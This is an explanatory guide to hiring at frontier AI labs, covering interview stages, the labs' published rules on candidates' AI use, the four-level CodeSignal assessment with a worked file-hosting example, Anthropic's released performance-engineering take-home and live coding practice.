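# Preparing for frontier AI lab hiring: published interview guides and online coding assessments

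## What the labs say about their hiring stages and the use of AI

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hire engineers, researchers and safety specialists through a series of stages that starts with a written application and ends with a day or two of interviews. The websites of these three companies describe roughly what the stages are, how long some replies take, which tools interviewers use and, at two of the three, when AI help breaks the rules. The labs publish much less about the questions or how they score the answers, so candidates rely on each other, coaching companies and journalists for that information.

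The tests a candidate takes depend on the role and the team. An online coding assessment is a timed programming test that the candidate takes alone in a browser, usually before any technical interview, and that software scores. A take-home test is a longer task that the candidate does in their own time and editor, and that the lab then reviews or scores. In a live coding interview, the candidate writes and runs code for about an hour while an interviewer watches. In a system design interview, the candidate plans a large software system and defends the choices in conversation. A research discussion covers the candidate's own research, or how they would investigate a question the interviewer sets. A values interview covers motives, ethics and views on AI risk; Anthropic calls its version the culture interview. The final interviews are the last block of several interviews, held over one or two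 days.

### OpenAI's stages and how long they take

The most numbers come from OpenAI's *Interview guide*, which in July 2026 had five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Stated wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Application and résumé review | The candidate applies for particular positions | Typically one week |
| Introductory calls | A hiring manager or recruiter asks about past work, motivations and goals | Within a week |
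| Skills-based assessment | One or more tests, such as pair coding, a take-home project or a technical test | Within a week |
| Final interviews | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people over 1–2 days, online unless the candidate prefers the San Francisco office | Within one week |
| Decision | The recruiter may ask for references | None |

OpenAI presents this as an example and warns that individual experiences differ. They differ most at the assessment, where each team picks its own format. Recruiters share the details and preparation material only after a candidate passes the introductory calls, so anyone who starts practising for a timed test when they apply may be preparing for the wrong format. IGotAnOffer, a coaching company, calls the process for software engineers decentralised and lists the recruiter's call and the hiring manager's interview as separate steps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI is piloting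 a 'mission interview' for candidates*, reported in October that the company had begun trying out an additional stage, its own values interview, starting with applicants to the marketing and human resources teams.

The four stated waits add up to about four weeks, not counting the time it takes to schedule the calls, complete the assessment (or a second one) and find a day when four to six interviewers are free. Coaching companies usually count from the first call, which leaves out the résumé review and reduces the stated waits to three weeks. Exponent, for example, puts the time from first call to decision at three to four weeks, which is possible only if scheduling goes very smoothly or recruiters answer early. In Design Gurus' *What Is the OpenAI Interview Process Like?*, candidates reported four to eight weeks, and more when scheduling slipped. IGotAnOffer gives two to eight weeks, and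 Interview Query's *OpenAI Software Engineer Interview Guide* gives up to four months for senior candidates. These companies sell interview preparation and their ranges are loose, but most of the ranges exceed the official total. A candidate with a deadline at another employer should probably plan for two months.

The wait for a first reply looks the least predictable. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then OpenAI's head of recruiting, said in the 2025 public talk *Careers at the Frontier* that his team was struggling to get back to everybody. In *How I Got a Job at OpenAI*, an engineer who later joined the company recounts that a first application in 2022 was unsuccessful, despite senior positions at Microsoft and Meta, and concludes that applying cold to a large company rarely works. This is one person's experience from several years ago, but it suggests that silence after an application is weak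 evidence about the applicant.

OpenAI says it looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, optimal performance and good test coverage in engineering interviews. Good coverage means that the candidate's tests exercise most of what the code does. OpenAI also evaluates communication and collaboration, and asks candidates to show the interviewer how they think through a problem. Design Gurus claim that most candidates ignore test coverage. If so, writing good tests is an easy way to do better than other candidates.

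Quiñonero Candela gave somewhat different advice. He told his audience that reaching the correct answer often doesn't matter much if candidates can explain their reasoning and convince the interviewer that they would have got there with more time. In a written advice sheet that followed the talk, OpenAI (2025) put this more mildly, saying that it cares less about a correct answer than about how the candidate arrived at it. But Quiñonero Candela was five weeks into his recruiting job and was addressing applicants for every kind of role. His advice can also apply only when a person is listening, because software that scores an online assessment measures only what the code does. For a coding interview, it is safer to follow the four published criteria and talk while working.

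OpenAI's general reading list consists of its Charter (a short statement of its principles), its research publications and any of its blog posts that interest the candidate. The technical list has two items. *Deep Learning*, a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, teaches the probability, optimisation and basic network designs that the field still uses, but it came out a year before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Spinning Up in Deep RL* is OpenAI's own 2018 course on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. The course covers proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that labs later used to fine-tune language models on human feedback, but not language models themselves. A research candidate can still learn the foundations from both but will need recent papers for later work. Neither is much help to a software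 engineer preparing to write fast, well-tested code in an hour.

### Anthropic's advice on what to apply as

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, did not list hiring stages or waiting times as of November 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, reports up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including the culture interview.

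Anthropic gives more detail about practical arrangements. All interviews take place over Google Meet. Technical candidates write code live in tools such as Colab, Google's browser-based notebook for running Python, and CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform whose timed format the next section describes. They may look things up, but Anthropic advises them to know basic syntax and the standard libraries well enough not to lose time searching.

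It also says that interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or contributions to open-source software belong at the top of a résumé. The company says that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, about half have PhDs, and some employees never went to college. OpenAI's recruiters look for similar evidence. Quiñonero Candela advised people without conventional backgrounds to build or write things and put them where a recruiter can find them, such as on GitHub.

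The most important advice on the page is that people with an engineering background should apply as engineers, even if they are more attracted to research. Anthropic says they will do better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. It gave a fuller explanation in the July 2025 version of the page, *Join the team making AI safe*. Most candidates, it wrote, have either a lot of engineering experience or a lot of research experience, with few in between, and it had tailored its interviews to that split. An engineer who applies as a researcher therefore sits interviews meant for people with a research record. Applying as an engineer should still leave plenty of room for research, since engineers at Anthropic do a good deal of it and appear as authors on all the company's papers, often as first author.

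Anthropic publishes no pass rates for the two routes, so readers have only its word for the claim about interview performance. The claim is believable, because a company has little to gain from steering good applicants into interviews that suit them badly. It doesn't help applicants who have both a few papers and a few years of production code, and they would do well to ask a recruiter before choosing.

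The choice matters more because an unsuccessful candidate may have to wait a year to try again, without learning what went wrong. Anthropic invites people to re-apply after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed, and it gives no feedback on résumés or interviews. In 2025, it described the 12-month wait as applying after unsuccessful interviews. Neither version of the policy makes clear whether the wait also applies to someone who never got an interview or now wants a different role.

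The two versions show how quickly such details go out of date. In July 2025 the coding tools were Colab and Replit; sixteen months later CodeSignal had replaced Replit. Anthropic also removed a request that candidates share their screens throughout each interview, and a statement that interviewers would watch how they weighed possible approaches and expect them to write, run and debug their solutions. Those expectations very likely still apply, and candidates should still be ready to share a screen. The 2026 version added a link to rules on AI use, a description of interviews for non-technical roles and a warning that genuine recruiters write only from anthropic.com addresses. The 12 months and the lack of feedback stayed the same. Anyone using an older guide to Anthropic's interviews should check the tools it names against the current page and the recruiter's email.

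### Google DeepMind's guide for candidates

Google DeepMind also publishes a guide, which lists four stages: initial interviews, skills interviews, final interviews, and decision and offer. It estimates that the whole process takes four to ten weeks, or longer if interviewers are hard to book. That is close to what candidates report from OpenAI, and easier to plan around than a set of separate one-week promises. The company refers readers to its careers page for more about the stages, but in November 2026 that page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, did not describe them. Candidates get role-specific information once they are invited to interview.

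DeepMind's published advice is mostly about how to answer interview questions. Many of its interviews are competency-based, meaning that the interviewer asks for past examples of a skill, and DeepMind recommends describing the situation, the task, the action taken and the result, in that order. It also wants candidates to think out loud, use data when describing their achievements and admit when they don't know something. Interviewers assess everyone against defined criteria, which the company doesn't list. Candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start, which may limit what they can share later.

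DeepMind accepts referrals only from employees who know the applicant and can vouch for their work, so messaging strangers on LinkedIn won't produce one. *Google's AI team tells job seekers its HR filters are unreliable* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reports that DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on the risks of advanced AI, encouraged applicants to fill in an extra form so that a team member would see their application. According to the document behind the story, there was a "non-trivial" chance that the system would wrongly screen out a CV or delay it too long. A company spokesperson denied that the system filters people out incorrectly, but confirmed that the form bypassed the recruiters' review. Applicants for safety roles therefore have good reason to look for a similar route in the team's hiring announcements.

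### Where candidates may use AI

Anthropic has the most detailed rules, which it adopted after reversing an earlier ban on AI assistants in applications. *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates* (Burleigh, 2025) reported in February 2025 that the company's job postings said "please do not use AI assistants during the application process". Anthropic said it wanted to understand people's interest in the company without an AI system in between, and to judge how they communicate unaided. The rule covered every opening, and Fortune (2025) was still reporting it in May.

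In July Anthropic relaxed it. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, suggested some practical motives: a ban is hard to police, and it looked unfair when the company used Claude, its own AI model, for much of its recruiting. The new rules, in Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), date from 10 July 2025 and were unchanged a year later. They apply to other AI tools as well as Claude:

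- **Application:** candidates write the first draft of the résumé and the answers themselves, and may then use AI to refine it.
- **Take-home tests:** no AI, unless Anthropic says otherwise.
- **Preparation:** candidates may use AI to research the company, practise answers and think of questions to ask.
- **Live interviews:** no AI, unless Anthropic says otherwise.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a candidate who has written that they led their team's migration to a new platform may ask Claude to help them quantify its effect. Candidates may not ask Claude to write their answers for a safety researcher position, because the result would be generic and might describe experiences they never had. The requirement that candidates write their own first draft therefore reflects the same concern as the February ban. Anthropic can't easily verify who wrote that draft, and the rule depends largely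 on honesty, but a candidate who invents a project may have to discuss it with an interviewer later.

Anthropic's general rule applies "unless Anthropic says otherwise," and its take-home test for performance engineers does allow AI. Candidates therefore need to read each test's instructions rather than assume the last test's rule still applies. In live coding interviews, candidates may search the web but may not use AI assistance. Anthropic doesn't address the AI-written answers that search engines now put above their results, so it is sensible to ask about them at the start of the interview or go straight to the documentation.

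OpenAI appears to have no public rule on candidates' use of AI. Its interview guide doesn't mention the subject, and the nearest substitute is advice from its recruiters. In OpenAI's *Get Hired Using ChatGPT* (2026), a recorded talk, the head of recruiting programs, Selena Ma, recommended ChatGPT for rehearsing interviews aloud and tightening a résumé, but warned against pasting in its text unedited. She said that people at OpenAI do read résumés, but only for a minute or perhaps 30 seconds, and that the first reader is usually a recruiter without an engineering background. Her advice is useful for applying and preparing, but it doesn't cover whether candidates may use ChatGPT during a take-home project or a technical test, and the lack of a published ban is not permission. The time to ask is when the recruiter sends the assessment details, preferably by email to get the answer in writing.

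Google DeepMind candidates may use AI to prepare, but not in live interviews or interview tasks unless the company tells them otherwise. The guide has no rule for the written application, but The Star reported that the safety team's form warned candidates that applications would be stronger without AI and that the people reading them were tired of answers that all sounded alike. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) describes a Google pilot that lets some software engineering candidates in the United States use an AI assistant in interviews. Google and Google DeepMind run their hiring separately, so the pilot may not cover DeepMind candidates.

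## Timed online coding assessments

Since 2023, candidates have described an online coding assessment at Anthropic that closely matches the Industry Coding Assessment, a standard test that CodeSignal sells to employers. The best guide to the test is CodeSignal's *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021), a technical brief with a complete sample project. CodeSignal's current help pages still give the same number of levels and the same time limit as the brief.

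### The format and the clock

The test is a single programming project with four levels and a 90-minute limit. Each level adds methods (named operations the program must carry out), and methods from earlier levels must keep working. CodeSignal designed the test for senior engineers and doesn't necessarily expect them to finish. Its brief suggests a time range for each level and how much code a candidate should have by the end of it. The last three columns add up those times at the fast end, midpoint and slow end of each range.

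| Level | What it adds | Suggested minutes | Total lines of code | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–4 simple methods | 10–15 | 15–20 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 1–2 methods that process the stored data | 20–30 | 30–45 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 3–5 methods, some of which extend earlier ones | 30–60 | 90–130 | 60 | 82.5 | 105 |
| 4 | 1–2 methods that must fit everything before them | 30–60 | 110–160 | 90 | 127.5 | 165 |

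At these speeds, only someone at the fast end of every range finishes. A candidate at the midpoints completes level 3 after 82.5 minutes, leaving seven and a half minutes for a level that should take at least 30. Some people are much quicker. In *I failed my Anthropic interview*, a candidate who did badly the first time reports finishing all the stages in about 35 minutes on a later attempt. The suggested times are a poor forecast for any one person, but they show which levels take the most work. Level 3 adds more than half of the code. Level 4 adds only 20–30 lines but has the same time allowance, presumably because most of the effort goes into changing old code without breaking it.

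CodeSignal rules out much of what people usually study for coding interviews. From level 2 onwards, tasks should not involve niche algorithms (its examples are binary search, two pointers and dynamic programming), third-party libraries, or advanced data structures beyond those built into the language. Levels 3 and 4 also exclude concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. Spending weeks on algorithm puzzles is therefore poor preparation for this test, though it may help in later interviews.

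Scores run from 200 to 600, and CodeSignal gives 200 only to people who submit nothing. In the sample, candidates earn partial credit for every test their code passes, so a half-working level is worth submitting. CodeSignal says candidates must press Submit to receive a score, but it also says their work is submitted automatically when time runs out. Relying on automatic submission would be unwise. The editor prompts candidates to submit with one minute left, which is too late to fix anything. Candidates can't pause the assessment, and the clock keeps running if they leave the page. The editor's History tab restores earlier solutions, which helps when a change for level 3 breaks something that worked at level 2.

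CodeSignal allows two attempts at this test in any 180-day period, and the second requires a new invitation from an employer. According to CodeSignal's *What is a cooldown period*, someone who has used both attempts has to share an old score with the next company that asks, and may not open another account to get around the limit. CodeSignal makes exceptions for technical failures, for scores older than the employer accepts, and for people who have only taken the test unsupervised and now need a supervised result. Anthropic normally asks unsuccessful candidates to wait a year, so a second attempt within 180 days will usually come through a different employer. Accepting an invitation just for practice is a bad idea because it uses up an attempt and may leave the candidate with only a poor score to share.

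Anyone who needs extra time because of a disability should ask before starting. CodeSignal now lets employers extend unsupervised standard tests to as much as three times the normal length (*Product Updates June 2026*, 2026), and Anthropic has a form for requesting accommodations.

### The file hosting sample, level by level

CodeSignal's sample project is a simplified file hosting service. Level 1 requires three methods. The first uploads a file with a name and a size, and raises an error if the name already exists. The second returns a file's size, or nothing if the file doesn't exist. The third copies a file to a new name, overwriting any file already there. The shortest solution uses a built-in dictionary to map each file name to its size.

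Level 2 adds a search that returns the ten largest files whose names start with a given prefix, breaking ties by name. A dictionary still works well here, since the program can filter the names, sort the matches by size and then name, and keep the first ten. A candidate who has used a dictionary for both levels has seen no problem with it so far.

At level 3, new versions of the methods take a timestamp, and a file may have a limited time to live. The dictionary stores only each file's size, so it has no room for a start time or a lifetime. The candidate can add two more dictionaries and keep all three consistent, or replace the number with a record and rewrite every line that treated it as a number. Both take time that the candidate needs for the new methods. Storing the size in a single-field record at level 1 would have taken a few extra lines, and level 3 would then only add two fields.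 It also helps if the lookup, copy and search methods all call one small function that checks whether a file is alive at a given time.

Level 4 adds one method, which rolls the whole service back to an earlier time. The record is no longer enough if the program overwrites or deletes old records. If a user copies a file over an existing one at time 4 and then rolls back to time 3, the program has to restore the old file but no longer has it. Deleting expired files causes the same problem, although it works for level 3.

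The design that works for all four levels keeps a list of versions for each file name, with each version recording the time of the change, the size, the start time and the lifetime. A lookup reads the latest version, and a rollback removes every version newer than the target time. Candidates can't be expected to build this at level 1, and the work would be wasted if level 4 required something else. But if all changes to the stored files go through one function, the candidate can add the version list later by rewriting that function and the matching one for lookups.

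The sample also leaves some behaviour undefined. Suppose a user uploads file *a* at time 0 with a lifetime of 10 seconds, copies it to *b* at time 4, and runs a search at time 12 that would match both names. File *a* has expired. Whether *b* has expired depends on what a copy inherits, and the specification is silent on that:

| Rule for the copy | *b* expires at | Search at 12 finds | Search at 15 finds |
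|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original's deadline | 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gets a new 10 seconds | 14 | *b* | Nothing |
| Has no lifetime, since the copy method doesn't take one | Never | *b* | *b* |

The tests determine which rule is right, and CodeSignal tells candidates to check them for requirements. It is sensible to pick the simplest reading, run the tests and change the rule if they fail. The change takes one line if the program stores the start time and lifetime separately and sets them in one place. A program that stores only the deadline can't give the copy a new 10 seconds, because it hasn't kept the original lifetime.

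The rollback instructions have a similar gap. If the user now rolls back to time 3, *b* disappears and *a* returns with seven seconds left. CodeSignal says all lifetimes "should be recalculated accordingly", but the method receives only the target time. *a* expires at 10 if later operations continue from time 3, but at 19 if they continue from time 12, in which case the program must have stored the latest timestamp.

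### What candidates report about Anthropic's version

In Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2023), an Anthropic candidate described a test with four levels of increasing difficulty, compared it to doing a week's class project in 90 minutes, and told readers to expect to run out of time. In May 2026, another candidate on the same site reported a test that split one problem into four stages and came before any contact with a person.

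CodeSignal advises people to read the whole sample before they start, but IGotAnOffer's *Anthropic software engineer interview* and several candidates report that each level of Anthropic's version opens only when the code passes all the tests for the previous one. This makes Anthropic's version harsher than the sample, because one failed test can block all the points in later levels. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), an applicant to Anthropic's research fellowship says that one test case kept them from the final level. In Taro's *Senior Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2024), a candidate got stuck on the second of four parts, compared it to the hardest class of algorithm puzzle, and received an automated rejection two days later. CodeSignal's framework limits level 2 to medium difficulty, so the problem may have been an unclear requirement. An engineer who spoke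 to the mock-interview company interviewing.io for *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions* found the written specification simple, but could only work out exactly what it meant by running the code repeatedly and checking which tests failed.

The main disagreement is over the number of levels. In *Anthropic's CodeSignal Assessment in 2026*, published in June, career coach Sundeep Teki wrote that the test appeared to have grown from four levels to six, citing three clients who had independently described the change within a month. Three people is a small sample, and Teki sells preparation for this test, ending the post with an offer of a coaching call. The post is also imprecise, since its opening scene has the fifth level appear "ninety minutes in", when the test should be over.

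IGotAnOffer's 2026 guide still describes four levels. A later guide from another preparation company, Hello Interview's *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guide*, gives four as the standard format but adds that candidates also report other versions, including one with six parts. This lends Teki some support, unless both drew on the same few people. CodeSignal's own standard test still has four levels, and its June release notes don't mention a change. But CodeSignal also lets employers write their own multi-level questions with automatic scoring, so Anthropic could have built a six-level test itself. Most likely some candidates get six levels and others get four. If the longer version is a custom test, the suggested times above don't apply to it, and the standard scoring and retake rules may not either.

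Teki's main advice is to spend the first twenty minutes on the data model, meaning how the program stores its information, before writing any features. This is hard to fit into CodeSignal's suggested times, which allow less than twenty minutes for all of level 1. Adding twenty minutes to the fastest times brings the total to 110 minutes, and adding it to the midpoints pushes the end of level 3 to 102.5 minutes, both past the limit. The planning would have to save at least twenty minutes later. That is possible, because CodeSignal warns that by level 4 a bad design is almost impossible to fix in time. But a candidate who can see only level 1 has little to plan with, and the precautions that helped in the file hosting sample (a record for each item, one function for reading the data and one for changing it) take about five minutes. Five minutes seems a better default than twenty, even for a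 six-level test.

A fellowship applicant on Glassdoor recalls that the email sent with the test in January 2025 said clean code didn't matter, only completion, correctness and speed. This contradicts Teki, who also writes that the point of the assessment was never speed. The applicant's account is second-hand and concerns one programme, but it is closer to the source than a coach's interpretation. Good design still matters under those criteria because it makes the later levels faster to complete, but comments, elegant naming and structure that later levels are unlikely to use can wait.

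A high score doesn't guarantee an interview. Hello Interview has reports of candidates advancing without full marks and of Anthropic rejecting others with perfect scores. The applicant who missed the final level by one test case also says their score was above the stated requirement. One likely reason is that Anthropic weighs other things too. Another fellowship applicant wrote on Glassdoor that they were told by email to expect a "holistic assessment" of the application, the CodeSignal result and written references.

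### Fellowships and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds four months of AI safety research. Anthropic lists the selection stages as an application with a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. It requires fluent Python but doesn't name the coding test. Applicants from January 2025 to March 2026 describe the same kind of four-part project that software engineering applicants get, and a candidate in Exponent's *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience* says the CodeSignal rounds tested implementation speed. Engineers and prospective fellows can therefore prepare for this stage in the same way.

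The same preparation has worked for other safety fellowships. Constellation, which handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship, also runs its own, called Astra. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), the applicant yeedrag reports that Astra accepted the CodeSignal score from MATS, a large AI safety research programme. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a 2024 applicant reports reusing a score from an Anthropic application. One good result can therefore save several hours of testing. yeedrag scored 600 with time to spare, puts the average MATS applicant's score at 540, and knows people who got in with 480 or 500.

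*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, compared scores with outcomes over several cohorts. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher CodeSignal score about 70–78% of the time. Among admitted applicants, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. Mentors rated only people who had passed selection, which narrows the range of scores and could hide a real link, but the analysis still recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. By autumn 2026, at least some MATS applicants were taking a different test. One applicant, writing in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, had to write evaluations of a language model's outputs with an AI assistant in the editor, scored 435 out of 600, and won a place with OpenAI's safety team.

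Knowing the platform is therefore not enough to prepare for the test. CodeSignal hosts tests with and without AI assistants, and when yeedrag applied to LASR, a London safety programme, the process included a CodeSignal test on classical machine learning with ten multiple-choice questions. The invitation should name the test, and the recruiter can confirm it.

Each team at OpenAI picks its own format, and the company seems to have no standard screen of this kind. IGotAnOffer names two other platforms, CoderPad and HackerRank, for its live coding sessions. In Glassdoor's *Software Engineer* (2025), a new graduate reports an online assessment with two very hard questions in two hours, which neither they nor an AI model consulted afterwards could solve. Another candidate on Glassdoor, in April 2026, had under an hour to pass the tests for a multi-part problem. Practising multi-part projects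 would have helped the second candidate much more than the first.

### How to practise

For the CodeSignal format, the public evidence supports a fairly simple routine:

1. Learn the editor in CodeSignal's free practice area. CodeSignal doesn't show employers what people do there.
2. Build the file hosting service from an empty file in 90 minutes, writing a few tests for each level. The requirements are no longer a surprise, so this mainly measures speed and accuracy.
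3. Move on to projects with unknown requirements. Hello Interview suggests taking a problem from the Design category on LeetCode, a site of practice problems, and then adding a requirement against the clock. It works better if someone else chooses the requirement. A friend can write four levels with tests and reveal them one at a time, and so can an AI model, since Anthropic allows AI in preparation. Two extra levels will cover the reported longer version.
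4. Run the tests after every method and write down when each level passes. If level 3 is slow, count how many old lines had to change. A high number points to the design, and a low one suggests practising the language itself.

During the real assessment, it makes sense to submit whenever another test passes and to stop starting new work about five minutes before the end. A large change left half finished when time runs out can break levels that were already earning points. CodeSignal doesn't state whether a worse final submission lowers the score, so it is safest to restore and submit the last good version.

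Memorising solutions to leaked questions is a poor use of preparation time. Teki claims that reviewers now watch for memorised code, and interviewing.io warns that interviewers may notice over-rehearsed answers, but neither offers evidence that anyone has failed for this reason. A more practical problem is that a program memorised for the old requirements may not meet new ones. One of Teki's clients had drilled a well-known question until she "could build it in her sleep", but she still struggled with the additional levels.

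The timed part of practice should be done without AI, and there is experimental evidence for this as well as the obvious argument that the real test usually forbids it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*​ (2026)

 describes an experiment with 55 students. Those with an AI assistant scored 89% on the programming task, against 69% for those without. Two days later, the AI group could recall less of their own code, and 41% of them couldn't reproduce a single line, compared with 4% of the others, as *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, the people who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more easily. Neither experiment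 involved job candidates, and recalling code matters less when it is still on the screen. But both suggest that good results in practice with an assistant will overstate how well a candidate can do alone.

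## Take-home tests and live technical interviews

Most of the labs' take-home tests are private, but Anthropic has released an old one. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), its designer, Tristan Hume, describes three versions of the test and explains why he had to replace the old one. The test is for performance engineers, who make AI models train and run faster on specialised chips. More than 1,000 candidates have completed it since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

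Anthropic allows AI on this test, an exception to its general rule for take-homes, though people sometimes cite the test as an example of a ban. When Claude caught up with the best applicants, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He decided against it because a ban would have been hard to enforce and he thought people should still be able to distinguish themselves with the tools they would have at work.

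### How the test works

Candidates receive a Python program that simulates an AI chip, and a second program that runs on it correctly but slowly. They rewrite the slow program to finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time. The starting code does one operation at a time, but one instruction can act on eight numbers at once, and several parts of the chip can work in the same cycle if the program bundles their instructions. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) lists the limits per cycle: 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, 6 operations on groups of eight numbers, 2 loads from memory, 2 stores and 1 operation that controls what runs next.

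The program moves 256 items through a branching tree of numbers for 16 steps. At each step, a calculation using the number at an item's current position determines whether the item goes left or right. Hume avoided a deep learning problem because most performance engineers had not worked in that field and could learn it on the job.

The difficulty lies in the number of look-ups in the tree, which is 256 × 16 = 4,096. At two loads per cycle, these take at least 2,048 cycles, however efficient the rest of the program is. A faster program has to avoid some of the look-ups. All the items start at the top of the tree, so they use the same number in the first step, one of two numbers in the second and one of four in the third. Loading each of those seven numbers once and sharing them removes 761 loads, which lowers the minimum to about 1,668 cycles, but the program then has to do some extra work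 to pick the right number for each item. The items return to the top after the eleventh step, so the program can share loads in the same way again.

This is very likely where Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck. It passed Anthropic's threshold in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that memory speed ruled out further progress. Hume says most people reach the same conclusion. When he told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. Candidates can learn from this to calculate the minimum for each type of operation before tuning and, once they get close to it, to look for operations they can avoid.

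### Why there are three versions

Hume wrote the first version in two weeks, after a post on Twitter attracted more promising applicants than Anthropic could interview. It gave candidates four hours and included a bug that they had to find first. One person in that first group scored far above the rest, and soon after joining he worked around a compiler bug that was holding up a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees, so the test seems to have helped candidates with little experience on paper. However, Hume gives no figures for how well scores predicted later performance, and Anthropic can't know how the people it rejected would have done.

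By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outscored almost every candidate. For the second version, Hume used Opus 4 to find the point where it began to struggle and started candidates there. He also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because finding a free four-hour block was delaying applications by weeks. This version lasted several months. Given two hours, Opus 4.5 matched the best human result, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

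Another suggestion was to require candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. Hume feared that they would end up just watching Claude, because people usually spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude would be far ahead. He tried a harder problem from his own work, about rearranging data in a chip's memory. Claude solved that too when he gave it more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems.

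The third version therefore uses puzzles that look much less like the job. Candidates write programs in a tiny, restrictive instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. Hume took the idea from Zachtronics puzzle games, and one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, should be good practice. He supplies no debugging tools. Candidates can add print statements or have an AI model build a debugger in a few minutes, and the test partly measures how they decide to spend that time. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' previous work. Hume wondered how long this version would last. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so applicants should be ready for a different test.

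### Practising on the released test

The original test is on GitHub, where anyone can try it without a time limit. Hume invited people who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best score when Opus 4.5 launched, to email the team their code and a résumé. This threshold is 17% lower than the 1,790 cycles Opus 4.5 reached in a casual session, which was about the best human score within two hours.

In July 2026, Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* listed much better results than these for newer models. Paradigm is an investment firm that runs a public leaderboard for the challenge. People have also beaten the 1,487 mark. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo describes understanding none of the code at first and using AI as a teacher until he got just below that score.

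| Cycles | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4, many hours | Hume |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | Hume |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | Hume |
| 1,474 | A newcomer learning with AI, no time limit | Tejo |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8, one three-hour run | Paradigm |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved setup | Hume |
| 1,218 | One person's attempt, February 2026 | sambhavg |
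| 999 | Claude Fable 5, one four-hour run | Paradigm |

Paradigm warns that its model scores are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Even so, a score just below 1,487 is no longer strong evidence of a candidate's ability, since a newer model can reach it unaided in an afternoon. Anthropic says in the instructions that the best human result is "substantially better" than any of the Opus 4.5 scores, but doesn't give the number. Anyone hoping to get an interview through their score should check the current instructions for a new threshold, and should probably aim well below 1,000.

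The test is useful practice at any score. A beginner's first two hours aren't comparable with Claude's, because the starting points differ. The released code takes 147,734 cycles, while Claude's scores come from a version that started at 18,532, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. A person has to make the program about eight times faster to reach that starting point. It makes sense to work alone until the chip's rules are familiar, then continue with an AI assistant, as in the real test. The download includes a script that checks whether the program still gives correct answers and which thresholds it meets.

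Most candidates will never take this test. Its methods matter for jobs that involve making code run fast, but a web developer would do better to prepare for the live interviews.

### Live coding interviews

Candidates who describe live coding interviews at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly report practical tasks that grow as the interviewer adds requirements. The format resembles the multi-level timed test, except that the interviewer can answer questions and can also notice if the candidate asks none. The code has to run, so outlining the right approach isn't enough.

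Hume's account describes one of Anthropic's live interview questions. He wrote it in 2023 from an unusual problem he had solved at work, hoping it would test problem solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. As of January 2026 Anthropic was still using the question, because its other live questions were no harder for AI. Answers given with an AI assistant's help would reveal very little about the candidate, which helps explain why the company normally forbids AI in live interviews.

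A request limiter is a good task to rehearse. Suppose a service accepts at most three requests from each user in any ten seconds. The program can enforce this by storing the time of each accepted request. If it only counted requests and reset the count every ten seconds, it could accept three at second 9 and three more at second 10. The candidate should also ask whether refused requests count towards the limit. If a user sends requests at seconds 0, 4, 8, 9 and 11, the program refuses the one at 9. It accepts the one at 11 if refused requests don't count, and refuses it if they do. A short test shows which rule the program follows, and writing it early also addresses test coverage, which OpenAI lists among its criteria.

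A practice partner can then change the requirements. For example, some requests might count double, or the program might have to delete old times before it runs out of memory. Two requests might also arrive at the same moment, and if the program checks the count for both before recording either, a fourth request gets through. CodeSignal's standard test excludes problems of this last kind, but a live interviewer may ask about them. A sensible limit for the whole exercise is fifty minutes, which Hume gives as the normal length of an interview. Candidates should practise in a plain editor with autocomplete turned off.

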